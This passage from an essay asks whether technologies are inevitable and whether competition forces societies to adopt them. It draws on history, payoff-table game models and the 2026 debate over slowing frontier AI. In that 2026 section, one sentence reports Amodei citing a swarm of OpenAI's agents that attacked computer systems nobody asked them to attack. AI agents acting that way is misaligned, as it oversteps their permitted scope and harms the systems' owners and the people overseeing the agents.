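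Those figures are high, but a weak regularity is enough to produce them. Suppose the 53 innovations fell into four equal-sized eras, always in the same sequence, with the order within each era completely random. Two such histories would still have a rank correlation of about 0.94. Kelly's result is therefore good evidence that sewing came after stone flakes everywhere, but it does little to show that people could not have swapped two inventions of the same era. The catalogue also leaves out anything that appeared in only one or two regions, which is where one would look for differences.

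Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that arose in separate civilisations. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts. He adds that the Incas used llamas as pack animals, though he thinks llamas could have pulled carts.

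The toys show that somebody in Mesoamerica must have thought of the wheel. In a post on The Technium, Kelly distinguishes two senses in which a technology can be inevitable. In the first, it only has to exist once. He calls this sense trivial, because some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything that can be built. In the second, people have to adopt it widely, which happens to few inventions. The Mesoamerican wheel was inevitable in the first sense at most.

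The example is weaker evidence of human choice than Drago suggests, though. If carts were hardly worth having without oxen, a society could lack them without anyone having decided against them. Physical circumstances would explain their absence, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that such circumstances govern technology.

Drago's other examples are technologies that people lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and by his account nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. These cases count against the idea that technology advances steadily, but how long concrete was lost depends on whether we mean the Roman recipe or any good concrete. By the nineteenth century builders again had excellent concrete, made with Portland cement,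 long before anyone could reproduce the Roman kind.

Wars have caused shorter, better documented separations. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and Clancy reports that the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject each year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans largely neglected. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems.

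During the Second World War, by contrast, six teams of nuclear physicists working in secret from one another all derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly describes the historian Spencer Weart's study of these teams, which were in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. The teams had started from the same published physics, and all knew the problem was important. This fits Clancy's distinction between trunk and twigs fairly well. People working separately converge on what they can all see is worth having, and otherwise go in different directions.

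### How long is "eventually"?

A determinist can answer all the counterexamples by allowing more time. Mexico City is full of cars today, and states cover nearly all the world's land. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable. He also objects that spreading a technology is different from inventing it. Mexico got its carts from the Spanish, so nobody knows whether Mesoamericans would have built any by now if the Spanish had not come.

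The claim that somebody will eventually invent a technology is untestable if it sets no time limit, because no delay could refute it. If an invention has some steady chance of appearing each year, however small, it will almost certainly appear given enough centuries. To make the claim testable, a determinist has to say in advance which prerequisites an invention needs and how soon after them it should appear.

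Barnett and colleagues come close to doing this once. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, and a two-year lag is the kind that step 2 predicts.

Other lags have been far longer. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, lists wheelbarrows, spectacles, barbed wire and anaesthesia as things that earlier societies could have made but never thought of. People embraced them once they saw them, so lack of demand is a poor explanation for the delay. Chemists had known how to make ether for about three centuries when surgeons began using it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s.

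One can always reply that some further prerequisite was missing, such as a different attitude to pain, and that may be right. But if the only evidence for this is that the invention had not yet come, step 2 is true by definition. Drago makes a similar complaint about how the essay treats technologies that governments have banned or restricted. He thinks Barnett and colleagues judge how decisive a technology is by whether people went on to develop it.

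### Inevitable given what?

Mokyr thinks that people who list simultaneous inventions are answering the wrong question. He asks whether anyone would have light bulbs if the Western world had never discovered electricity, rather than whether we would have them if Edison had never lived. His answer is basically no, and he says that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

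His reason is that co-inventors are less independent than they look. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but Kelly notes that both had first read Thomas Malthus on population. Hall and Héroult worked on opposite sides of the Atlantic but drew on much the same chemistry. When several people with the same background knowledge make the same invention, it shows that the invention was likely *given* that knowledge.

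Mokyr puts this in terms of conditional probability. Let T be the event that somebody invents a technique and K the event that people acquire the knowledge behind it. Then

P(T) = P(T | K) × P(K) + P(T | no K) × P(no K).

Suppose a technique has a 95 per cent chance of being invented if people have the relevant knowledge, and a 1 per cent chance, by lucky accident, if they don't. If that knowledge has a 30 per cent chance of emerging, the technique has only a 29 per cent chance overall. But in the histories where people acquire the knowledge, several of them might well invent the technique at about the same time, and a historian there would be tempted to call it inevitable.

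Bacteriology is one of Mokyr's examples. Between 1880 and 1900 researchers identified a new disease-causing germ about every two years, because Robert Koch's methods had made the next discovery fairly obvious. Those methods needed good microscopes, and Mokyr traces the crucial improvement to around 1830, when an amateur optician named Joseph J. Lister worked out how to combine lenses so that they distorted the image far less. Researchers were bound to find the germs once they had the method and the instrument, but it is much less clear that somebody was bound to do Lister's work.

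Knowledge may also exist without anyone turning it into a working technique. Many societies have studied nature with no thought of practical use. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal and Gottfried Leibniz designed calculating machines that the craftsmen of their time could not make properly. Six wartime teams derived the four-factor formula. Four treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build a bomb.

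Finally, people have to select the technique over its rivals, and Mokyr thinks their preferences and prejudices affect the result. In 2001 he gave the airship and the electric car as examples of losing techniques that everyone dismissed as things that "never could have been". The electric car has since come back and now accounts for more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. A determinist could fairly claim this as a case of convergence, although it took most of a century.

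Small uncertainties add up over a long sequence. If each of ten successive steps is 95 per cent likely given the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 60 per cent chance. But this is the probability of one route, and there may be others. Mokyr himself mentions that Chinese navigators found their latitude at sea without the geometry and Ptolemaic astronomy that Europeans relied on. A break in one route matters less when more routes lead to the same capability.

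Mokyr's claim about a world without the West cannot be checked, and it seems too confident about what other societies could have discovered in another thousand years. His general point still holds, but it applies less to decisions today than to the distant past. Barnett and colleagues discuss choices made now, when the electricity, the chips and the published research on neural networks already exist. Nobody can make that knowledge uncertain again. The knowledge that future steps will need is still uncertain, and so is what people will do with the knowledge they have.

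### A large space with a few good places in it

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy adapts the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment about replaying the evolution of life. He asks how different technology would be by now in a parallel world whose history diverged from ours soon after our species evolved. He thinks path dependence in technology is "probably quite strong, but not without limits".

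Clancy's case for strong path dependence starts from the fact that new technologies often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of these, and Clancy thinks they choose which to try rather haphazardly. Some of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead tends to grow because popular options attract more investment. Two worlds could easily try different combinations and end up with different dominant technologies.

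The limits arise because most combinations are useless. If only a small part of the space of combinations is useful, the size of the whole space matters less. The regularities of nature are also the same for everybody, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Human inventors can also look ahead, whereas evolution relies on chance mutations for each improvement. Clancy thinks policy can greatly influence the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear one way or another.

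Kelly believes much more firmly in inevitability, but he similarly thinks that the electric bulb was inevitable and Edison's version was not. He counts 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament, wiring and base. He illustrates the distinction with an estimate from the inventor Danny Hillis, who supposes that thousands of people may think of a possibility at the same time, roughly one in ten gets through each successive stage of working it out, and usually only one persuades the world to adopt the result. So as an idea turns into a product, fewer people could have produced the same thing.

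This agreement between a mild sceptic and a committed believer is some reason to accept their shared conclusion. But Barnett and colleagues also think the order and manner of development are largely fixed, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the main technologies will arrive.

### Arrival without a date

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the defensible part of the claim more carefully as the *technological completion conjecture*: if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will be obtained.

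The conjecture applies only if research continues, so human extinction or a permanent end to research would not refute it. It covers capabilities, such as curing bacterial infections, but not which drugs provide them. It also doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Suppose people in one world learn to make vaccines against artificial viruses ten years before they learn to make the viruses, while people in another learn the same things in the reverse order. Both worlds fit the conjecture, but the first would be a better place to live.

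Bostrom concluded that even if a dangerous technology will arrive sooner or later, one can still try to delay it and to speed up whatever would make it safer. People call this *differential technological development*, which means trying to get protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

Allan Dafoe's favourite example of an invention that could have come earlier is the seatbelt. He told 80,000 Hours that since it does not depend on the combustion engine, people could in principle have invented it before the car and had it ready when cars began to spread, instead of waiting decades for it. He also mentions vaccines developed ahead of an expected disease, and substitutes such as wind and solar power that might have become cheap early enough to displace fossil fuels.

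Drago thinks the last of these has partly happened. Renewable energy could not compete with coal and oil for a long time, but some people saw the damage fossil fuels were doing and paid to develop alternatives anyway. Subsidies kept the industry in business until it could compete on cost. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a technology comes when ordinary incentives call for it. It does not refute the completion conjecture, because cheap solar power might well have arrived later without the subsidies. But the delay would still have mattered, because people would have burned more fossil fuel in the meantime.

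Drago's other main case is the Apollo programme, in which the American government raced the Soviet Union to put people on the Moon. When the programme began, the technology did not exist and there was no market demand for it. Drago credits the programme with bringing some technologies forward by decades and creating an early market for integrated circuits. Apollo is very strong evidence that governments can change when a technology arrives, but weaker evidence that they can permanently redirect technology, since nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

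Dafoe thinks differential development is very important and considers the whole field of AI safety an example of it. But he has doubts about whether people can do it, because they have to identify two paths that are both viable with some extra effort and predict where each one leads.

He argues that it is hard to see even one viable next step, because anyone who could do so reliably could build a great business on it. A choice would make a difference only if someone could see two such steps and nobody else was already pursuing the better one. Predicting the consequences is harder still, because each path opens up further technologies with indirect effects, and people have a poor record of foreseeing even direct effects.

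These doubts seem strongest against attempts to choose between whole technological futures, and weaker against attempts to invent something like the seatbelt early. That would have required foreseeing only that vehicles would get faster and sometimes crash. The argument from business opportunities also assumes that the inventor could profit. When most of the benefit goes to other people, as it often does with safety measures, an invention may be obvious and worthwhile and still have nobody working on it.

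Dafoe also has a more specific reason to think timing is hard to change, at least in AI. Researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting a network's settings to reduce its errors, long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Once computing became very cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have noticed how well the method worked. The breakthrough could therefore hardly have come much earlier or later than it did.

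This is a better argument than a list of simultaneous inventions because it explains both ends of the window. The late end seems hard to change, since it depends only on many curious people having access to cheap machines. The early end is easier to change because it depends on how much someone is willing to pay. If the price of computing halves every two years, a buyer willing to pay 32 times as much can have the same amount of computing ten years sooner.

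Drago thinks something like this happened with AI. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return, and Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. He believes such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. If Dafoe is right about the late end of the window, "decades" is probably too long for the basic breakthrough, which many others could have made once computing became cheaper. An estimate of decades is more plausible for the very large systems that followed, which no doctoral student could have afforded to train.

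## Does competition force societies to adopt what gives an advantage?

Once somebody has invented a technology, people still have to decide whether to use it. Mesoamericans, for example, had the wheel but never built carts. Anyone who thinks such decisions make little difference in the long run needs to explain why a society that declines a useful technology would end up with it anyway. Allan Dafoe has a detailed explanation, which he calls *military-economic adaptationism*.

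An old argument against determinism is that technology only opens a door, and people choose whether to go through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he accepts the part about the door, but thinks military and economic competition pushes people through. His account has roughly four steps:

1. A new technology makes something possible. Many groups ignore it or use it however they like.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger.
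3. The other groups come under pressure. They adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the group that has it.
4. Most groups see this coming and adopt early, before anyone attacks them or takes their trade.

Dafoe needs step 4, anticipation, because wars are rare enough that a historian studying a single decade may not see one. He compares anticipation to a wind tunnel. Aircraft designers test their ideas in a tunnel and build the ones that pass, instead of building every plane to see whether it crashes. Similarly, a government may reform its army because it fears a neighbour. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection*.

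He admits that step 4 makes the theory hard to test. If ministers build railways because they fear invasion, historians can credit either competition between states or the ministers' nationalism. People can also anticipate a threat that doesn't exist, as the Americans did when they raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany.

The Scholar's Stage essay *Darwin and War in Ancient China Sengoku Japan and Early Modern Europe* gives a reason to doubt that societies adopt advantages mainly because they anticipate being defeated without them. Governments often made their major reforms in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons unrelated to foreign enemies, while some modern states have been through terrible wars and remained weak. The essay concludes that war selects for strong government without causing it, much as evolution selects for camouflage. If that is right, a society can do without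 an advantage for a long time, until a stronger society defeats it.

Dafoe describes several layers of selection, with psychology and local circumstances at the bottom, then culture, then economic and military competition, and the natural environment at the top. Two friends can make whatever art they like, but to spread it everywhere they need money and must avoid provoking too much opposition. A society that supports itself economically still has to survive its neighbours, and one that defeats its neighbours may still ruin the land it lives on. The upper layers leave a good deal undecided. For example, competition might force a country to buy modern artillery, but it is unlikely to determine the country's music.

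The theory applies best over long periods, to large groups, and when competition is fierce. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not set its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but pointed out that warnings about falling behind a rival still influence domestic politics. Such a warning is a much weaker force than an invasion, though, and voters can ignore it.

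### Four premises and a game

Competition leaves people little choice about a technology only if four things are true:

1. The technology gives a large advantage, and gives it quickly.
2. Nothing else does nearly the same job.
3. Rivals cannot make an agreement that they can enforce.
4. Those who go without it lose out within the period that matters.

Even very important technologies can give an advantage too slowly to force others to adopt them. Electricity and computers changed warfare enormously, but much of the change came slowly, through higher productivity across the economy. States that fall behind also tend to survive longer than firms that do. A firm can go bankrupt within a year or two, but since 1945 very few states have disappeared through conquest, even among poor and badly armed ones.

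A simple game shows how the premises work together. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. In each pair of numbers, A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by adopting, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call such a choice *dominant*. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both countries adopt and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

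The result depends on the premises. If a substitute does nearly the same job as the weapon, a lone adopter gains little, so its payoff might fall from 4 to 2.5. Neither country would then want to adopt the weapon while the other held back. If going without the weapon does a country little harm, its payoff for holding back when its rival adopts might rise from 0 to 2. It would then prefer to hold back in that situation, so one country could have the weapon indefinitely while the other went without.

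An enforceable agreement also changes the payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a country that secretly adopts the weapon, and a country that has kept its word can then impose sanctions that reduce the cheat's payoff by 3 points. The average penalty is 1.5 points, so a lone adopter's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If both countries cheat, neither can punish the other.

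| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A adopts** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by cheating on a partner that holds back. But mutual adoption is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to cheat still gets 1 from adopting and 0 from holding back. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*) from adopting, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Inspections and penalties are therefore not enough without some confidence in the other side. If an outside body could fine both countries even when both cheated, each would expect −0.5 from mutual adoption, and holding back would be better whatever the other country did.

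Early detection can deter cheating even without sanctions. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating has time to build the weapon too, so that both end up with 1. If the chance of catching a cheat is *q*, a cheat expects 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying whenever *q* is above one third. But if the weapon gives its first owner a decisive lead within weeks, detection comes too late for the rival to catch up, and the countries need far better inspection or much harsher penalties.

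### Japan, Britain and Sweden

Dafoe tested his mechanism on Japan, a society that had gone against what competition seemed to require. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese armies used them heavily in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled a unified Japan from the early seventeenth century, then gathered the gunmakers in one place and, by Dafoe's account, paid them not to make guns. Lords still kept guns in their armouries and villagers used them to scare animals off the crops, so Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is too strong. But the Japanese did little to improve their guns for some two centuries, while Europeans improved theirs a great deal.

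In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. He said he would return with more ships, and Japan signed a treaty with him the following year. After fifteen years of upheaval, the Meiji Restoration brought new rulers to power in the emperor's name, and they set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

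Dafoe's mechanism predicts the sudden reversal. The two quiet centuries before it also fit his premises, because the shoguns could enforce their rules on every lord within Japan and the sea made invasion difficult. Wiblin remarks that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice could last only as long as the Western powers left it alone, which seems right. But several generations of Japanese lived under that choice, so whether it mattered depends on the period considered. Dafoe also says that few cases are this clean, so Japan illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to how often it operates.

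His other historical example comes from Thomas Hughes. Britain at first had many small, local electricity systems, which Hughes thought suited the country's ideas about local democracy. They became too expensive, and Britain built a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the grid was working by the mid-1930s. The First World War had exposed the weakness of the local systems, yet the decision came in peacetime and was largely about cost. So the case supports the economic part of his mechanism better than the military part. Competition also didn't determine who owned the industry. Britain nationalised it in 1948 and privatised it in 1990, while keeping much the same grid.

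Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* compares how evenly power was spread among the world's states between 1820 and 2008 with how quickly countries adopted twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors. It measures power by each state's share of population, military strength, energy use, and iron and steel production. Milner and Solstad reason that when power is spread more evenly, governments face more challenges from abroad, so leaders have more reason to overrule the landowners and established firms that usually resist new technology.

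Their main analysis has 82,567 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year. When the concentration of power was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) below average, use of the technologies per person grew about 31 per cent faster, at about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. At those rates, use would double in about 13 years instead of 17. The difference was larger than those they found for war, civil war or a similar-sized change in how democratic a country was. It was about a fifth larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which do little for a country's defence.

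They also found that changes in the concentration of power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that technology was driving the balance of power over the short term, though they accept that such a test cannot prove a cause.

The sample is less informative than its size suggests. Every country has the same figure for the world's concentration of power in a given year, so in effect there are only 188 years to compare. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis with one observation per year and found that concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. Even those years are not independent, because the balance of power usually changes little from one year to the next.

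Sweden's railways show how the pressure might work. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways. Large landowners opposed the railways, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War began in October 1853, parliament agreed to a large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. The Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, so they were responding to a new threat rather than a new discovery. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

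Milner and Solstad's results are good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but weaker evidence that it forces countries to adopt technologies they would otherwise have refused permanently, because countries also adopted the same technologies in calmer periods, only more slowly. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for the twenty technologies they studied.

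Milner and Solstad also note that powerful states find it easier to cooperate when there are few of them. Though bitter rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Concentrated power may therefore weaken the pressure to adopt a technology and make an enforceable agreement easier to reach.

### Technologies that people held back

People have restricted or abandoned quite a few technologies that somebody wanted to use.

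| Technology | What people decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain banned it in 2001. | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. |
| Nuclear power | American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Germany closed its last ones in 2023. | Reactors still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity and most of France's. |
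| Spread of nuclear weapons | States began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. | Nine states have the weapons. |
| Blinding lasers | States agreed a ban in 1995, which took effect in 1998. | No army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale. |
| Supersonic airliners | Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. | Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. No airline has offered supersonic flights since. |
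| Genetically modified crops in Europe | The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban their cultivation. | European farmers grow very little except one type of maize, mostly in Spain. |

Barnett and colleagues have two replies to examples like these. They argue that a society can easily give up a technology, such as nuclear power, when it has a good substitute. They also argue that too little time has passed in the case of human cloning, which they call an apparently "genuine counterexample". They think cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and people have been able to attempt it for only about a generation.

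The reply about substitutes works well for nuclear power and two of the other cases. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept every other way of disabling an enemy, including lasers that only dazzle. Passengers who could not fly on Concorde took an ordinary jet, which was slower and far cheaper. In each case, giving up the technology did little harm compared with being conquered or bankrupted.

The same reply works only partly for genetically modified crops. Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its animals, so it gets some of the benefit without growing the crop. But European farmers have mostly gone without the technology for more than 25 years while competitors in the Americas used it. They could do so partly because subsidies and tariffs protect them. A determinist can correctly say that the advantage was modest. Still, governments decided how much competition their farmers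 would face, which is one way to make the fourth premise false.

Barnett and colleagues are right that we can learn little from the cloning ban about technologies with quick benefits. It may be too early to judge whether restraint on cloning will last, but so far it shows that people can hold back for at least a generation when they find something repugnant and gain little from it.

The spread of nuclear weapons is the most important case because Barnett and colleagues use it as their main example of failed restraint over a technology with no substitute. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and more than half a century later nine countries have it. Many others could have built one. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

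Neither reply explains this fully. The treaty has been in force since 1970, so lack of time is not the reason. Some countries, such as Japan and Germany, have a substitute of a kind in the United States' promise to defend them, but South Africa had no such promise. The treaty also resembles the second version of the game, because inspectors look for cheating and cheaters risk sanctions. Countries without the bomb have mostly kept their land and trade. Ukraine is the obvious exception. It had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

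The case against Barnett and colleagues holds, but only in a limited form. States have kept nuclear weapons, the most powerful in history, from spreading to most of the countries that could have acquired them. But they have not eliminated these weapons, and no treaty stopped the first few powers from building them. This record gives reason to hope that the number of countries with a dangerous technology can be limited, but much less reason to hope that no country will have it.

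Barnett and colleagues also list restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies used licensing and censorship against the printing press, but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. These technologies were fairly easy to copy in secret. A uranium enrichment plant is large, expensive and hard to hide, which helps explain why governments have done better with nuclear weapons. Developers likewise need enormous data centres to train the strongest AI models, but anyone who steals a finished model can copy it like any other file.

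### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Barnett and colleagues argue that any country that declines advanced AI will quickly fall far behind, because AI can raise productivity in almost every kind of work. If they are right, AI meets the premises that the technology gives a large advantage and has no substitute. Several events in 2026 tested whether competitors could still agree to go more slowly.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. The situation they describe is close to the first version of the game.

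On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's.
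- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. They play the same role as the inspectors in the game, because rivals are unlikely to trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

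Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the proposal on the same day, and he counts Microsoft's chief executive among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Parekh describes Washington and Beijing's response as a "pass".

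The White House's position was mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei credited it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended measures similar to his evaluators. But he was still asking for legislation, and neither the hotline nor a recommendation obliges a company to slow down.

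The company heads' support is weak evidence that they would hold back, because a public statement is easy to make. Some also had more reason to agree than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, while a company that is behind has more reason to cheat. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but that companies should not police themselves, because it takes regulation to change their incentives.

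Within the United States, the government seems able to provide that regulation if it wants to. Parekh recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. So American companies lack an enforceable agreement largely because the political will is missing.

Amodei hopes that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic recruits people who like one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This fits Dafoe's mechanism well, because companies adopt whatever helps them recruit scarce talent. A race to the top works for practices that employees and customers reward, but it is less likely to lead a company to give up an advantage worth billions.

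On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, so it now had public shareholders who might object to the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

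Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the pause would achieve much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model estimated the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

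The main reason Lifland gives for this estimate is that Anthropic delayed one training run *without stopping its research*. A company that keeps inventing better methods during a delay can make up most of the lost time when training begins. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that competition makes restraint pointless, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if one company, or all of them, stopped research too.

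Forecasts for Amodei's other proposal support the same conclusion. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Waiting period | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to the automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) |
| 14 days | 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
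| 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They also note that a four-month delay is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Still, a rule that applied throughout would delay AI by more than the length of a single wait, since each wait slows the work on later models.

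Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

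He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

In the second version of the game, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely to do the same. Lifland hopes a pause would make China confident enough to hold back too. Amodei fears that America would hold back while China does not, leaving America with the 0. The risk of a pause depends on how long it lasts and how soon the Americans could detect Chinese progress and catch up. If America leads by six to twelve months, a pause of a few weeks risks little, but one of several years would be reckless without an agreement that both sides could verify.

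## When a process forgets its starting point and when it does not

Sweden was slow to build railways and Japan was slow to improve its guns, but both later caught up with their rivals. In other cases, an early difference is permanent or even grows. A few small mathematical models show what distinguishes the two kinds of case, and economists and biologists have studied real examples of both.

### A country that keeps changing its mind

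Suppose a country is either open to foreign trade or closed to it. Each year, an open country has a chance *a* of closing, and a closed country has a chance *b* of opening. If *p* is the chance that the country is open this year, then its chance of being open next year is

(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

Now compare two copies of the country, one that starts open and one that starts closed. Both follow the same rule, so when we subtract one chance from the other, the *b* on its own cancels out. The gap between the two copies therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* − *b* every year. It starts at 1, because one copy is certainly open and the other certainly closed, so after *t* years it is

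(1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*.

If both chances are 1 per cent a year, the starting point matters less and less:

| Years later | Chance of being open, if it started open | Chance of being open, if it started closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 82 points |
| 50 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 100 | 57% | 43% | 13 points |
| 500 | 50.002% | 49.998% | 0.004 points |

The policy in year 500 is decision-independent for whoever chose the starting policy. Neither policy is better than the other in this model, and nothing pushes the country towards either. The effect of the first choice fades only because later governments keep reversing the policy. The first choice still matters to people who live in the first few centuries. Over all the years, the copy that starts open spends about 50 more years open, on average, than the other copy.

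The speed of fading depends entirely on how often reversals happen. If *a* and *b* were each 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent of the gap would remain after five centuries. So anyone who thinks a choice will *wash out*, meaning that its effects will fade until the world is as it would have been anyway, needs some estimate of this rate. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes a similar rate in his model of the far future.)

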